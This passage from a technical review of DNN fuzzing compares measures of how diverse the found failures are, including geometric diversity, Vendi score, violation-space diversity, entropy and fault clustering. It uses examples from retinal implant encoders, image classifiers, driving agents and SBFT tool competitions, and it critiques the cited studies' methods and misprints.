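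The usual remedy is to score samples of equal size. Downing and colleagues draw five random samples of 200 failures from each fuzzing run and report the mean score. The number of failures in each sample is also well below the number of VGG-16 features, which is 512. For geometric diversity, averaging the logarithms of the determinants is better, because the largest of five raw determinants can be many times the other four combined.

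The order of sampling and removing duplicates also matters, though neither order gives a sample of 200 for encoder C. Drawing 200 of its failures and then removing duplicates would leave about nine images, whereas removing duplicates first would leave only 40 to draw from.

Sampling also tends to miss rare failures. If one failure in a log of 10,000 is unlike all the others, a sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including it, and the chance that at least one of five such samples includes it is just under 10%. The most interesting failure in the log will therefore usually have no effect on the score.

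### Choosing a measure

Mironov and Prokhorenkova set out three properties that a diversity measure should have for sets of a fixed size. The score should rise when any distance between two items increases, rise when a duplicate is replaced with something new, and change only slightly when the distances change slightly. None of the existing measures they examined has all three properties. They constructed two measures that do, but computing them is NP-hard, which in practice limits them to small sets.

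Their counterexample for the determinant uses three items. Items 1 and 3 have a similarity of 0.6, and items 2 and 3 have a similarity of 0.7. Raising the similarity between items 1 and 2 from 0.2 to 0.3 should make the set less diverse, but it raises the determinant from 0.278 to 0.312. Moving items 1 and 2 closer together lowers the determinant, but item 3 now lies further from the plane they span, which raises it by more.

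In one example, moving one of three points on a circle further from the other two lowered the Vendi score from 1.941 to 1.916. Two of the vectors in that example are more than 90 degrees apart, and their cosine similarity becomes strongly negative as they approach opposite directions. Vectors whose features are never negative, such as features rescaled to run from 0 to 1, can't be more than 90 degrees apart.

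Computing time is rarely a reason to choose one practical measure over another. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that computing geometric diversity for sets of up to 400 images took seconds, including feature extraction. The Vendi score's computing time grows with the cube of the number of images, which usually limits it to about 20,000 images. With cosine similarity, a shortcut makes the time proportional to the number of images, for a fixed number of features.

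In the table, *n* is the number of images and *m* is the number of features. Every measure that uses feature vectors also misses differences between images that the feature network does not encode.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | near-duplicates anywhere in the set | the number of exact copies, which the tester must delete first | time proportional to *n*³ plus feature extraction; no more images than features |
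| Standard deviation | overall spread, and copies piled up in one place | copies piled up in several distant places | time proportional to *n* × *m* |
| Normalized compression distance | repeated content in files of any type | the number of classes in sets of 100 images | about an hour per 100 images |
| Vendi score, order 1 | the effective number of kinds, including the effect of copies | rare kinds, if a few others dominate | time proportional to *n*³, or *m*² × *n* with cosine similarity |

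## Measuring how different the failing outputs are

A thousand photographs of unrelated scenes can all overcharge the same electrode. The log would then score high on every measure of input diversity, even though a developer might have only one fault to fix. Similar photographs can also cause different failures. A photograph of a window might overcharge electrode 17, a slightly shifted copy might overcharge electrode 18, and a brighter copy might exceed the limit on total current. VGG-16 would probably produce nearly the same feature vector for all three.

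Testers therefore also measure output diversity, which is how much the wrong outputs or behaviours differ from one another. This usually requires no separate feature network, because the outputs are already numbers or labels. But the tester still has to decide which differences matter, and that depends on whether the model controls an implant, names objects or steers a car.

### Violation-space diversity

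Downing and colleagues compare failures by where on the electrode array they break a limit, and by how much. Their measure, violation-space diversity, takes four steps:

1. For each electrode, divide the timing and the charge by their limits and subtract 1. Replace any negative result with 0. This gives the excess over each limit.
2. Add the electrode's amplitude, so that each electrode has three numbers.
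3. Join the numbers for all electrodes into one vector per test. For the retinal implant, each vector has 675 entries.
4. Compute the standard deviation of these vectors across the failing tests, in the same way as for image features.

The electrode from the earlier example, with a timing ratio of 1.2, a charge ratio of 0.76 and an amplitude of 40 µA, contributes the numbers 0.2, 0 and 40. As with geometric diversity, the final score is the mean over five random samples of 200 failures. The printed formula omits the last entry, the last electrode's amplitude, but this is presumably another error.

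A more important uncertainty is the units, because Downing and colleagues describe the amplitudes as raw but the vectors as normalized, and don't explain how they get from one to the other. Suppose half the failures exceed electrode 17's charge limit by 20%, and the other half exceed electrode 18's by the same amount. Each entry has a standard deviation of 0.1, and together they contribute 0.14. Now suppose a third, safe electrode has an amplitude of 30 µA in half the tests and 50 µA in the rest. With raw amplitudes, that entry alone has a standard deviation of 10, so the score would depend almost entirely on a harmless variation.

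Rescaling every entry to run from 0 to 1, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues do with image features, solves this problem but discards information about how severe the violations are. An electrode that exceeds its limit in one test out of 200 would contribute the same amount whether the excess was 0.1% or 300%. It is probably better to divide all amplitudes by one fixed number, such as the highest amplitude the device can deliver, and leave the excesses unscaled.

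The limits on total current and on the number of active electrodes apply to the whole array, so they have no per-electrode excess and affect the measure only through the amplitudes. This works tolerably for total current, which is the sum of the amplitudes, but it can fail badly for the number of active electrodes. Suppose one test puts 0.01 µA on each of electrodes 1 to 101, and another puts 0.01 µA on each of electrodes 125 to 225. Both tests break the limit of 100 active electrodes and they share no active electrodes, yet their vectors are only 0.14 µA apart. Raising a single electrode from 40 to 41 µA would move a vector seven times as far. A tester who cares about these limits can append the two whole-array excesses to the vector, weighted enough to matter among the other 675 entries.

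The cortical encoder varies only amplitude, so the timing excess is always zero and the charge excess depends only on the amplitude. All three numbers for an electrode therefore carry the same information.

The measure also has the same weakness as the standard deviation, which can be high even when the failures are all copies of two very different ones. The table shows this for the charge excess alone, assuming that each failure overcharges only one electrode.

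| Failures in the log | Score |
|---|---|
| All overcharge one electrode by 100% | 0 |
| Half overcharge one electrode and half another, all by 100% | 0.71 |
| Equal shares at all 225 electrodes, all by 100% | 1.00 |
| All at one electrode, half by 10% and half by 300% | 1.45 |

Downing and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that violations occur across different electrodes instead of clustering in one region, but the last row has the highest score and involves a single electrode. The measure also ignores the layout of the array, so it treats two neighbouring electrodes as no more alike than two at opposite edges.

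### Counting kinds of failure

A tester can avoid these problems by giving each failure a label, such as the electrode with the largest excess, and measuring how evenly the failures spread across the labels. If *p*ᵢ is the share of failures with label *i*, the Shannon entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

and e^*H* is the effective number of kinds. It equals the Vendi score of order 1 when any two failures are either identical or wholly different.

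Suppose a log contains 1,000 failures at eight electrodes, with 970 at one electrode and the other 30 shared as equally as possible among the remaining seven. The dominant electrode contributes −0.97 × ln 0.97 = 0.030 to the entropy, and the other seven together contribute 0.163. The total is 0.193, so the effective number of electrodes is e^0.193, or about 1.2. If the failures were spread evenly, with 125 at each electrode, the effective number would be 8. The count of affected electrodes is 8 in both cases, so it is worth reporting alongside the effective number but not in place of it.

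The label matters when one test breaks several limits. If every failure overcharges the same eight electrodes, counting each overcharged electrode separately gives eight equal shares and an effective number of 8, although all the failures are the same. Using the full set of broken limits as the label corrects this, but it can divide failures too finely. The retinal implant has 452 limits, and every neighbouring electrode that barely crosses a limit would create a new kind of failure. Labelling each failure by its largest excess is a reasonable compromise, though it hides any pattern in the smaller excesses.

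### Pairs of labels

The obvious way to label a classifier's failure is by its pair of true and predicted classes, such as a 7 classified as a 1. Ten classes allow 90 wrong pairs. Regression fuzzing looks for inputs that an old version of a model classified correctly and a new version gets wrong. The same pairs suit this task because they show which confusions the update introduced.

The same pair of true and predicted labels can have several causes, however. A model may mistake 7s for 1s both when the strokes are thin and when the digit is tilted. A single cause can also produce many pairs. Suppose a classifier labels every dark photograph a truck, and a tester gives it equal numbers of dark photographs from ten classes, including trucks. The failures fall evenly into nine pairs, so the effective number of pairs is 9, but all the variety comes from the seeds. The effective number of predicted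 labels is 1. Reporting both numbers makes this pattern easy to spot.

Grouping failures by pairs of true and predicted class requires the true class to be right. Fuzzers usually copy it from the seed, but a mutation can change what the picture shows. With 1,000 classes there are 999,000 possible pairs of different classes, so many failures may each fall in a different pair unless the tester first merges similar classes, such as breeds of dog.

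### Trajectories of agents

An agent's wrong output is a sequence of actions and their results. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) compared such sequences by clustering them. For parking and driving they recorded the vehicle's position over time, and for a walking robot they recorded its height, which shows how it falls. They padded shorter runs with zeros to match the longest and grouped the results with *k*-means, which sorts vectors into *k* clusters around *k* average points. They pooled the failures from all the search methods before clustering so that they could compare the methods on the same clusters.

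Each method then received two scores:

coverage = (clusters that contain at least one of its failures) / *k*

normalized entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ / log₂ *k*

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the method's failures in cluster *i*. (The printed entropy formula lacks the minus sign.) The entropy score is 0 when all failures are in one cluster and 1 when they are spread evenly over all the clusters. Biagiola and Tonella also applied the procedure to the starting configurations to measure input diversity.

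The quantity recorded can change what the clusters mean. Clusters of car positions partly reflect the shapes of the roads, because two cars on differently shaped roads follow different paths even if both drift off the outside of the first bend. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the car's distance from the centre line on a similar driving task, which removes most of that effect.

Padding with zeros also makes a car that leaves the road early appear to return to the centre and stay there, because a distance of zero from the centre line describes perfect driving. Comparing runs step by step also treats two identical swerves as different if one happens 20 steps later. Aligning the runs at the moment of failure and comparing a fixed number of steps before it would avoid both problems.

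The tester must also choose *k*, the number of clusters. Biagiola and Tonella used the silhouette score, which rewards clusters that are compact and far apart, and accepted a larger *k* only if it raised the best score so far by at least 20%. That rule favours a few broad clusters. Xu and colleagues argue that reporting coverage for a single *k* can bias a comparison, so they report it for every *k* from 2 to 40. On the driving task, for example, several competing methods covered more clusters than theirs when *k* was small, but theirs covered the most when *k* was large.

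A grid has the same problem. He et al. count two crashes as distinct if they fall in different cells of their joint grid. In the game with cooperating agents, one fuzzer found an average of 185.4 crashes per run, which occupied 104.8 cells with 5 bins per dimension and 184.6 cells with 100 bins. On the finer grid, the number of distinct crashes nearly equalled the raw count, so it hardly measured diversity.

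### Behaviour maps for driving systems

In a behaviour map, the tester chooses the axes of the grid, as in quality-diversity search, and places each failure in a cell. A driving-test competition held at the SBFT workshop on fuzzing and search-based testing adopted such a map in 2023. The competing tools generate roads that make a simulated car leave its lane. Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, describe its four axes:

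- how many directions the road covers
- the road's sharpest curvature
- the standard deviation of the steering angle
- how close the car drives to the edges of its lane, on average

Each axis has ten intervals, which makes 10,000 cells. The organisers computed the features only for the 30 metres before and after the point where the car left the lane, because the rest of a long road has little to do with the failure. A tool's score for one run was

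(cells that its failures filled in that run) / (cells that all the tools filled in all their runs).

This denominator makes a tool's score depend on its competitors. A tool that fills 20 cells scores 0.10 if all the tools together fill 200, but its score drops to 0.07 if a new competitor fills 100 cells that no other tool filled. Two of the four axes also describe the road rather than the driving, so the map mixes input diversity with output diversity. A tester can measure the two separately by making a map for each. Zohdinasab and colleagues also report the sparseness of the filled cells, which helps because the number of filled cells doesn't show whether they are clustered or far apart.

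The 2024 competition combined the map with clusters. Biagiola and Klikovits (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, give the formula as

Div = 0.5 × *FM* + 0.25 × *C*_cov + 0.25 × *C*_ent,

where *FM* is the map score, and *C*_cov and *C*_ent are the coverage and normalized entropy of clusters based on the same four features. The table shows the averages for BeamNG.AI, the driving program that comes with the simulator.

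| Tool | Failures per run | *FM* | *C*_cov | *C*_ent | Div |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptAngle | 167.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| CRAG | 41.2 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

OptAngle found more than three times as many failures as either of the other methods, but had the lowest diversity. On the other driving system, a neural network called Dave-2, however, CRAG had both the most failures and the highest diversity.

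Although entropy has only a quarter of the weight, it accounts for more than half of every score in the table. The logarithm makes its values high. For example, failures spread evenly over 26 of 100 clusters have a coverage of 0.26 but a normalized entropy of 0.71. The effective number of clusters would be 26, which is easier to compare with the coverage.

The 2024 formula is best treated as one year's convention, because later competitions set different tasks. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the workshop's self-driving track covered regression testing that year. A tester should also check what any "diversity" score measures. In a separate contest, *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) defined diversity as the mean curvature of the roads that tools selected from existing collections. This average doesn't measure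 how much the roads differ from one another, and it includes roads on which the car passed. A hundred copies of one sharp bend would score higher than a mixture of sharp and gentle bends. The five tools and a random baseline all had average scores between 0.030 and 0.040, and the organisers found no clear difference between them.

### Reading input and output diversity together

Input and output diversity are most useful as a pair, because each of the four combinations calls for a different next step.

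| Inputs | Outputs | Probable explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | The fuzzer has copied one failure | Keep one example, then restart the search from other seeds |
| Different | Similar | One fault that many inputs trigger, or a wrong limit | Check the failure rule, then look for the cause in the shared output |
| Similar | Different | The model is unstable around a few inputs, or its outputs vary at random | Rerun the inputs unchanged, then test small changes one at a time |
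| Different | Different | Several faults, or many invalid inputs | Check validity, then group the failures into probable faults |

When similar inputs produce similar failing outputs, this shows more about how the fuzzer searched than about the model, which may have many other faults that the fuzzer never reached. When different inputs produce similar failing outputs, the fault may be urgent because ordinary use is more likely to trigger it. It can also hide other faults, so the tester should fuzz the model again after fixing it.

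The tester needs reference points to decide what counts as similar. For inputs, 200 mutants of one image give a low reference score for diversity, and 200 unrelated photographs give a high one. For outputs, the tester can mutate one failing input and use the outputs of the mutants that also fail as the low reference. An even spread of outputs over all the labels can serve as the high reference.

In Biagiola and Tonella's driving tests, one search method found an average of 42 failures with very different inputs but similar outputs. The roads had a normalized entropy of 98%, while the car's trajectories had only 13%. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) describes a search that aims to diversify failures by finding inputs that are both diverse and likely to fail. A tester who uses a tool like this, which diversifies only the inputs, should still measure how diverse the outputs are.

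Downing and colleagues plot their fuzzers on a combined diversity score, which hides how much of the diversity is in the inputs and how much is in the violations. A log with varied inputs and identical violations could get the same score as one with the reverse.

Separate scores for inputs and outputs can still mislead if the log mixes different kinds of failure. Suppose 500 unrelated photographs all overcharge electrode 17, and 500 near-copies of another photograph overcharge 100 other electrodes, with five copies for each electrode. If the near-copies count as one kind of input, the effective number of kinds is about 45 for the inputs and 20 for the outputs. These scores resemble the bottom row of the table, but the log contains one widespread failure and one unstable photograph. To detect this, the tester can compute input diversity for each failing electrode and output diversity for each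 group of similar images. This would give 500 kinds of input for electrode 17 and 100 kinds of output for the copied photograph.

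## Grouping failures into probable faults

Diversity scores describe a whole log, but a developer who wants to repair the model also needs to know which failures share a cause and roughly how many separate faults there are. Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimate the faults in image classifiers by clustering the wrong predictions and treating each cluster as one fault. They adapted the idea from earlier work by Fahmy and colleagues and by Attaoui and colleagues, and used the clusters to test whether diverse test sets reveal more faults.

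### From wrong predictions to clusters

The method has five steps:

1. Run the trained classifier on its training images and its test images, and keep every image it gets wrong. The training errors give the clustering more examples to work with.
2. Describe each wrong prediction by 514 numbers: the image's 512 VGG-16 features, its true class and the class that the model predicted.
3. Reduce these to a smaller set of numbers with UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then lays the points out in fewer dimensions so that linked points stay close. In 514 dimensions, points are spread so thinly that dense regions are hard to find.
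4. Group the reduced points with HDBSCAN, the density-based method that GPTrace uses for software crashes. It accepts clusters of any shape, whereas *k*-means works best on rounded ones and forces every point into a cluster.
5. Remove the stray points, which lie in sparse regions and belong to no cluster.

One cluster might contain forty photographs of deer against a bright sky that the model misclassifies as birds. Including the true and predicted classes in the clustering inputs helps separate these from similar photographs that the model misclassifies as horses.

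The table gives the results for all six combinations of network and dataset. The second column counts training and test errors together.

| Network and images | Wrong predictions | Clusters | Stray test images | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 9,270 | 85 | 58 of 1,215 | 0.64 |
| LeNet-1, handwritten digits | 11,296 | 137 | 72 of 1,542 | 0.71 |
| LeNet-4, clothing | 6,793 | 141 | 101 of 1,157 | 0.65 |
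| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 2,880 | 187 | 56 of 1,707 | 0.71 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 3,575 | 177 | 78 of 1,384 | 0.75 |
| LeNet-5, house numbers | 3,160 | 147 | 213 of 3,009 | 0.69 |

The first network made 9,270 wrong predictions, which formed 85 clusters, an average of about 109 per cluster. The 12-layer network made less than a third as many wrong predictions, but they formed more than twice as many clusters.

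The two networks for handwritten digits were unusually weak. The LeNet-5 labelled only 87.85% of the test digits correctly, leaving 1,215 errors to cluster. A well-trained LeNet-5 gets about 99% right, which would leave around 100 errors and probably far fewer clusters.

### Choices that change the count

The number of clusters depends on settings the tester picks, such as how many neighbours UMAP uses and how many points HDBSCAN requires in a cluster. Aghababaeyan's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability* (2024), which includes the study, reports that the group tried more than 500 combinations of settings for each network and dataset. The group chose among them using two scores and also inspected heatmaps of the features in each cluster.

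One of the scores is the silhouette. If a point's average distance is *a* to the rest of its own cluster and *b* to the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is

(*b* − *a*) / the larger of *a* and *b*.

Averages of 0.64 to 0.75 mean that a typical point lies about three to four times as far from the nearest other cluster as from its own. The second score, DBCV, compares densities within and between clusters, which suits irregular shapes better. Both scores may overstate how distinct the clusters are, because UMAP can make loosely grouped points look well separated, and picking the best of 500 settings raises the scores further.

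The tester also has to decide how much weight to give the two class labels. Suppose two images differ by 0.2 on each of the 512 features, which contributes 512 × 0.04 = 20.5 to their squared distance. If the labels are scaled from 0 to 1 like the features, a different predicted class adds at most 1, so it barely affects the clustering. If the labels run from 0 to 9, it can add 81 and outweigh the image features. Numbering the classes also arbitrarily puts a 7 read as a 1 closer to a 7 read as a 2 than to a 7 read as a 9. The tester can avoid this by giving each class its own column, with a stated weight.

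A simple baseline groups the errors by their pair of true and predicted classes, which gives at most 90 groups without using any image features. The first network has 85 clusters, which is close to that maximum. The other networks have between 137 and 187, so at least some of the pairs must be divided among several clusters. Using the labels can also split a single fault, such as a tendency to call every dark photograph a truck, across groups with different true classes.

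The strays make up 3% to 9% of the wrong test predictions. Aghababaeyan and colleagues drop them because they can't assign them to a fault. Aghababaeyan acknowledges that the method therefore underestimates the number of faults, but argues in the thesis that this is acceptable because frequent faults matter more. Dropping strays is a poor rule for safety limits, where a stray may be the only example of a dangerous breach. The tester should keep the strays in a separate list and look at them one by one.

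Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered natural images, but a fuzzer's log may contain five hundred mutants of one photograph. These mutants form a dense region simply because they come from the same photograph, so HDBSCAN may return one cluster per seed instead of one per fault. Before clustering, the tester can keep one example of each kind of failure per seed. To compare fuzzers, the tester should pool their failures and cluster them once, as Biagiola and Tonella did with trajectories.

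A prosthesis encoder does not predict a class, so the tester could replace the two labels with a description of the violation, such as the limit the output exceeds most and the position of the electrode.

### The retraining check

If a network misclassifies all the images in a cluster for the same reason, retraining it on some of them should correct its errors on the rest. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this on the two CIFAR-10 networks, using the ten largest clusters for each. They added a random 85% of a cluster's images to the original training set, retrained the network and tested it on the other 15%. They repeated this five times per cluster and also tested the retrained networks on all the other clusters. The original networks would score 0% on all these tests, since the clusters contain only images they misclassified.

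| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the cluster | Lowest and highest | Accuracy on other clusters | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.64% | 55% to 80% | 27.74% | 27.06% to 28.60% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 56.5% to 78.4% | 29.80% | 28% to 31% |

The ten printed results for the 12-layer network average 64.64%, so the 66.64% is probably a misprint. With either figure, training on a cluster helped the rest of that cluster more than twice as much as it helped other clusters, so at least the large clusters are not arbitrary. Fahmy and colleagues had already found that retraining with images from such clusters improved accuracy, but that alone didn't show that different clusters need different repairs.

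The retrained networks also got more than a quarter of the images in the other clusters right. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that fixing one fault may partly fix related ones. But the gain was nearly the same whichever cluster the networks were retrained on, which suggests that much of it came from retraining itself. Two networks of the same design make partly different mistakes, so a retrained network will by chance get right some images that the original got wrong. The study lacked a control network retrained without any cluster images. If such a network also scored about 28% on the clusters, retraining alone would explain the gain.

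Another possible cause is the make-up of the clusters. About 41% of the 12-layer network's errors, and 61% of ResNet20's, came from the training set. The retraining data included that whole set, so unless the group removed those images, the retrained network had already seen some of the images they tested it on. This would raise the accuracy on all clusters, so the gap in accuracy between clusters is better evidence than either figure alone.

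Even the gap doesn't prove that a cluster has one cause. Suppose a cluster consists of cats that the model labels as dogs. Retraining on more of these cats, correctly labelled, teaches the model to label similar pictures "cat", whether it had misclassified them because of their ears or their backgrounds. To check for this, the tester could retrain on the same number of misclassified cats from other clusters and see whether that fixes the original cluster equally well.

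The ten clusters are also only about 5% of each network's total. Most of the others are too small for this test. The 12-layer network's clusters average about 15 images, and 15% of that is about two.

Another helpful test would be to plant faults on purpose, for example by mislabelling dark trucks and, separately, rotated birds in the training data, and then check whether the clustering recovers the planted groups. The planted faults would serve as a list of known bugs, much like the one Klees and colleagues had for cxxfilt.

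The other works without access to training, which a black-box tester usually lacks. The tester guesses what the images in a cluster share, makes new images with and without that property, and compares how often they fail. Suppose the tester guesses that bright skies make the model label deer as birds. The tester can take 100 new deer photographs that the model labels correctly and brighten only the sky. If 60 of them now fail, compared with 5 when the tester brightens an equal area of grass instead, the sky is a probable cause. If the tester can't guess what a cluster's images share, the cluster may still be real, but the developer will find it harder to use.

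### Do diverse test sets reveal more faults?

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used clusters as a proxy for faults to test whether more diverse test sets reveal more faults. For each network, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 images). They computed each set's diversity and counted the clusters that its mispredicted images fell into.

They then computed the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings of the same sets. If *d* is the difference between a set's rank by diversity and its rank by faults, and there are *n* sets without ties, then

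*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The result is 1 if the rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The group also tested seven coverage criteria, all using activations. Each measure has 30 correlations, one for each combination of six networks and five set sizes. The table shows how many were positive and statistically significant (*p* ≤ 0.05).

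| Measure | What it is based on | Significant, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | image features | 30 |
| Standard deviation | image features | 10 |
| Binned neuron coverage | ranges of activation that the tests reach | 5 |
| Top-*k* neuron coverage | neurons among the most active in their layer | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, by likelihood | how improbable the activations are, given the training data | 3 |
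| Neuron coverage | neurons above a threshold | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | activations outside the range seen in training | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | activations above the range seen in training | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, by distance | distance of the activations from those in training | 0 |

The correlation between geometric diversity and faults ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 and averaged about 0.31. Neuron coverage correlated significantly with faults only for LeNet-5 on handwritten digits, in sets of 400 and 1,000. Of the 210 correlations for the seven coverage criteria, 18 were significant and positive, and three were significant and negative. A few printed entries can't be right (with 60 sets, a correlation of 0.30 doesn't have a *p*-value of 0.33), so these counts may be slightly off, but the contrast with geometric diversity is large.

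A correlation of 0.3 is still modest. Among 60 sets, a set's two ranks would typically differ by about 20 places, compared with 24 if the rankings were unrelated. The more diverse of two random sets would reveal more faults about 60% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance. Diversity might help somewhat in choosing among many candidate sets, but a single set's score is a weak predictor of how many faults it will reveal. Aghababaeyan points out that clustering errors may hide a stronger relationship, which is plausible because noise in either quantity usually weakens a correlation.

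The correlations for geometric diversity are also surprisingly uniform. If the true correlation were 0.3 everywhere, estimates from 60 sets each would have a standard deviation of about 0.12, and only about 20 of the 30 would be significant. Their actual standard deviation is below 0.04, and all 30 are significant. The correlations for coverage vary much more. For boundary coverage on LeNet-1, for example, they range from −0.30 to 0.32 across the five set sizes. Overlap between the random sets could make some of the estimates similar, but not those from different datasets. Repeating the experiment with new sets would show whether the effect is this stable.

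In a test set of 100 digits, LeNet-5 gets about 12 wrong. If the 85 clusters were equally common, those 12 errors would fall into about 11 different clusters, so the number of faults would nearly equal the number of errors. Yet in preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between diversity and the error rate. This result is easier to explain if a few clusters contain most of the errors.

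The test sets were random samples of ordinary images. A fuzzer's test sets contain mutated inputs and come from a guided search, so a relationship found in the random samples may not hold for them.

### Shared image features

Geometric diversity would correlate with the number of faults even if the clusters had nothing to do with the causes of the failures. It measures how spread out the images are in VGG-16's features, and the clusters are mostly groups in the same features. The more two failing images differ in these features, the more they raise the diversity score and the more likely they are to count as two faults. The coverage criteria don't use VGG-16, so this overlap doesn't raise their correlation with the number of faults.

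Aghababaeyan and colleagues worried about a version of this problem, that a diverse test set might cover more fault clusters only because it covers more clusters of any kind. To check, they clustered the entire test data, including the images that the networks labelled correctly, and counted how many of these clusters each test set covered. Across two networks and four set sizes, the eight correlations between this count and the number of faults ranged from −0.27 to 0.17, and the only significant one was negative. They concluded that the overall variety of a test set didn't explain the result.

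The check counts against that explanation, but it doesn't rule out the more direct one, because it doesn't separate the features used to measure diversity from those used for clustering. The failing images are part of the test set, so their spread affects both the set's diversity score and the number of fault clusters, however many general clusters the set covers. This effect would be weak, since only about one image in six to eight fails in these networks, but the correlation is also weak.

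The tester could check for this in two ways. One is to compute diversity with one feature network and build the clusters with another, such as DINOv2. This would reduce the overlap but not remove it, because networks trained on similar photographs encode many of the same differences. The other is a placebo test, in which the tester randomly picks as many correctly labelled images as there are errors and runs the same procedure on them as if they were failures. If diversity also correlates at about 0.3 with the number of placebo clusters, the original correlation is no evidence about faults.

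### The case for aiming at wrong labels

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* that testers of classifiers should stop using diversity to guide the search. Diversity works in ordinary software, they say, because a large program can contain many kinds of bug in unknown places, so it makes sense to run as much of the code as possible. When testers look for one specific kind of bug, a directed search works better. For instance, to find two operations that interfere when they run at the same time, a fuzzer should prefer inputs that bring the program closer to code that can run concurrently.

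A classifier resembles the second case. Its arithmetic is simple and repetitive, and the tester is looking for one well-defined event, a wrong label. The output scores also show how close an input is to causing it. If *f*ᵢ is the score for the correct class *i*, Wang and colleagues use the margin

max over *j* ≠ *i* of (*f*ⱼ(*x*) − *f*ᵢ(*x*)).

If a classifier scores a picture of a cat 5.0 for "cat", 4.2 for "dog" and 1.0 for "ship", the margin is 4.2 − 5.0 = −0.8. The picture is misclassified when the margin rises above 0, so a mutation that raises it to −0.1 has nearly caused a failure. Another mutation might change the network's activations far more but leave the margin at −0.8. A search for novelty would rank this second mutation higher, even though it brings the picture no closer to a failure.

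The margin can be computed from output scores alone, so it works in a black-box setting. Probabilities are enough, because the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between the raw scores. The group also tried ranking mutants by the usual training loss, which gave almost the same order.

A third approach uses gradients to estimate the score of a mutant without running it. If a mutation changes the input by Δ*x*, then

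*f*(*x* + Δ*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + Δ*x*ᵀ∇*f*(*x*).

One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to rank any number of mutants, but the estimate is accurate only for small changes and requires access to the network's internals.

In the experiments, the fuzzer made a batch of mutants from each test image, kept the one that a given signal ranked highest and mutated it again, for up to five rounds. The group tested natural changes (shifting, zooming, rotating, shearing, blurring, and altering brightness or contrast) separately from small distortions that people wouldn't notice. The main rival signal ranks mutants higher the more their activations differ from those of the original image, either in a middle layer or in the output scores. The table shows the percentage of images that a VGG-16 classifier with 100 classes still labelled correctly after five rounds. Before fuzzing, it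 labelled 67.73% correctly, and lower numbers mean a more successful search.

| Signal | Access needed | Natural changes | Small distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | output scores | 0.01% | 59.97% |
| Loss estimated from gradients | gradients | 13.89% | 2.06% |
| Difference from the original, middle layer | activations | 0.77% | 67.60% |
| Difference from the original, output scores | output scores | 0.23% | 67.16% |
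| Neuron coverage | activations | 4.51% | 67.67% |

With natural changes, the margin was the best signal from the first round. After three rounds, the model still labeled only 0.05% of the images correctly with the margin, compared with 0.33% and 0.92% with the two versions of the main rival. The gap was wider for LeNet-5 on handwritten digits. After five rounds, it labeled no images correctly with the margin, 1.88% and 9.13% with the two versions of the rival, and 77.66% with neuron coverage. The margin gave similar results without true labels, when the model's own answer to the unaltered image was treated as correct.

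With small distortions, the diversity signals achieved almost nothing. Their rankings of the mutants were barely closer to the ranking by loss than a random order would be. But the large success in that column came from gradients, which a black-box tester doesn't have. With output scores alone, selecting mutants by margin reduced accuracy by about 8 points. That selection was limited to 140 random distortions per round, whereas gradients give the most promising direction directly. Zhang and colleagues' DeepSearch gets around this limit with repeated queries.

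The argument is strong for classifiers, and the margin did better than the diversity signals on all eight combinations of network and dataset. When a fuzzer can see output scores, they are its best guide to the next wrong label.

Some of the failures behind the near-zero accuracies may be invalid, however. The experiments assume that natural changes never alter the right answer, even after five rounds, but the fuzzer could apply several geometric changes in a row, which DeepHunter forbids.

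### Finding failures and describing them

Wang and colleagues count misclassified images but don't estimate how many faults caused them. Each seed counts at most once, so near-duplicates of a single photograph don't inflate the result. Still, if nearly all 10,000 seeds failed for one reason, such as a weakness to blur, the score would be the same as if they had failed because of fifty different weaknesses.

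The diversity that Wang and colleagues tested also differs from what Aghababaeyan and colleagues measure. The main rival signal in their experiments measures how far a mutant has moved from its own original, while geometric diversity measures how much the members of a set differ from one another. A mutant can be far from its original and still resemble many earlier failures. The experiments are therefore good evidence against using distance from the original to find wrong labels, but they don't show whether a varied set of failures reveals more faults. Wang and colleagues say that diversity can be useful for other goals, such as detecting that a system treats one group of people worse than another, which tests from a single group can't reveal. They also think that diversity may suit systems that combine a network with ordinary software.

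Finding failures and describing them are separate tasks, so a tester can use the margin to steer the search and clustering to sort the results. Some methods already combine the two tasks during the search. DeepHyperion scores each digit by almost the same margin, but its map keeps the easiest failures from crowding out the rest. Aghababaeyan describes DeepGD, the group's later method for selecting test images, as looking for inputs that are both diverse and likely to reveal faults.

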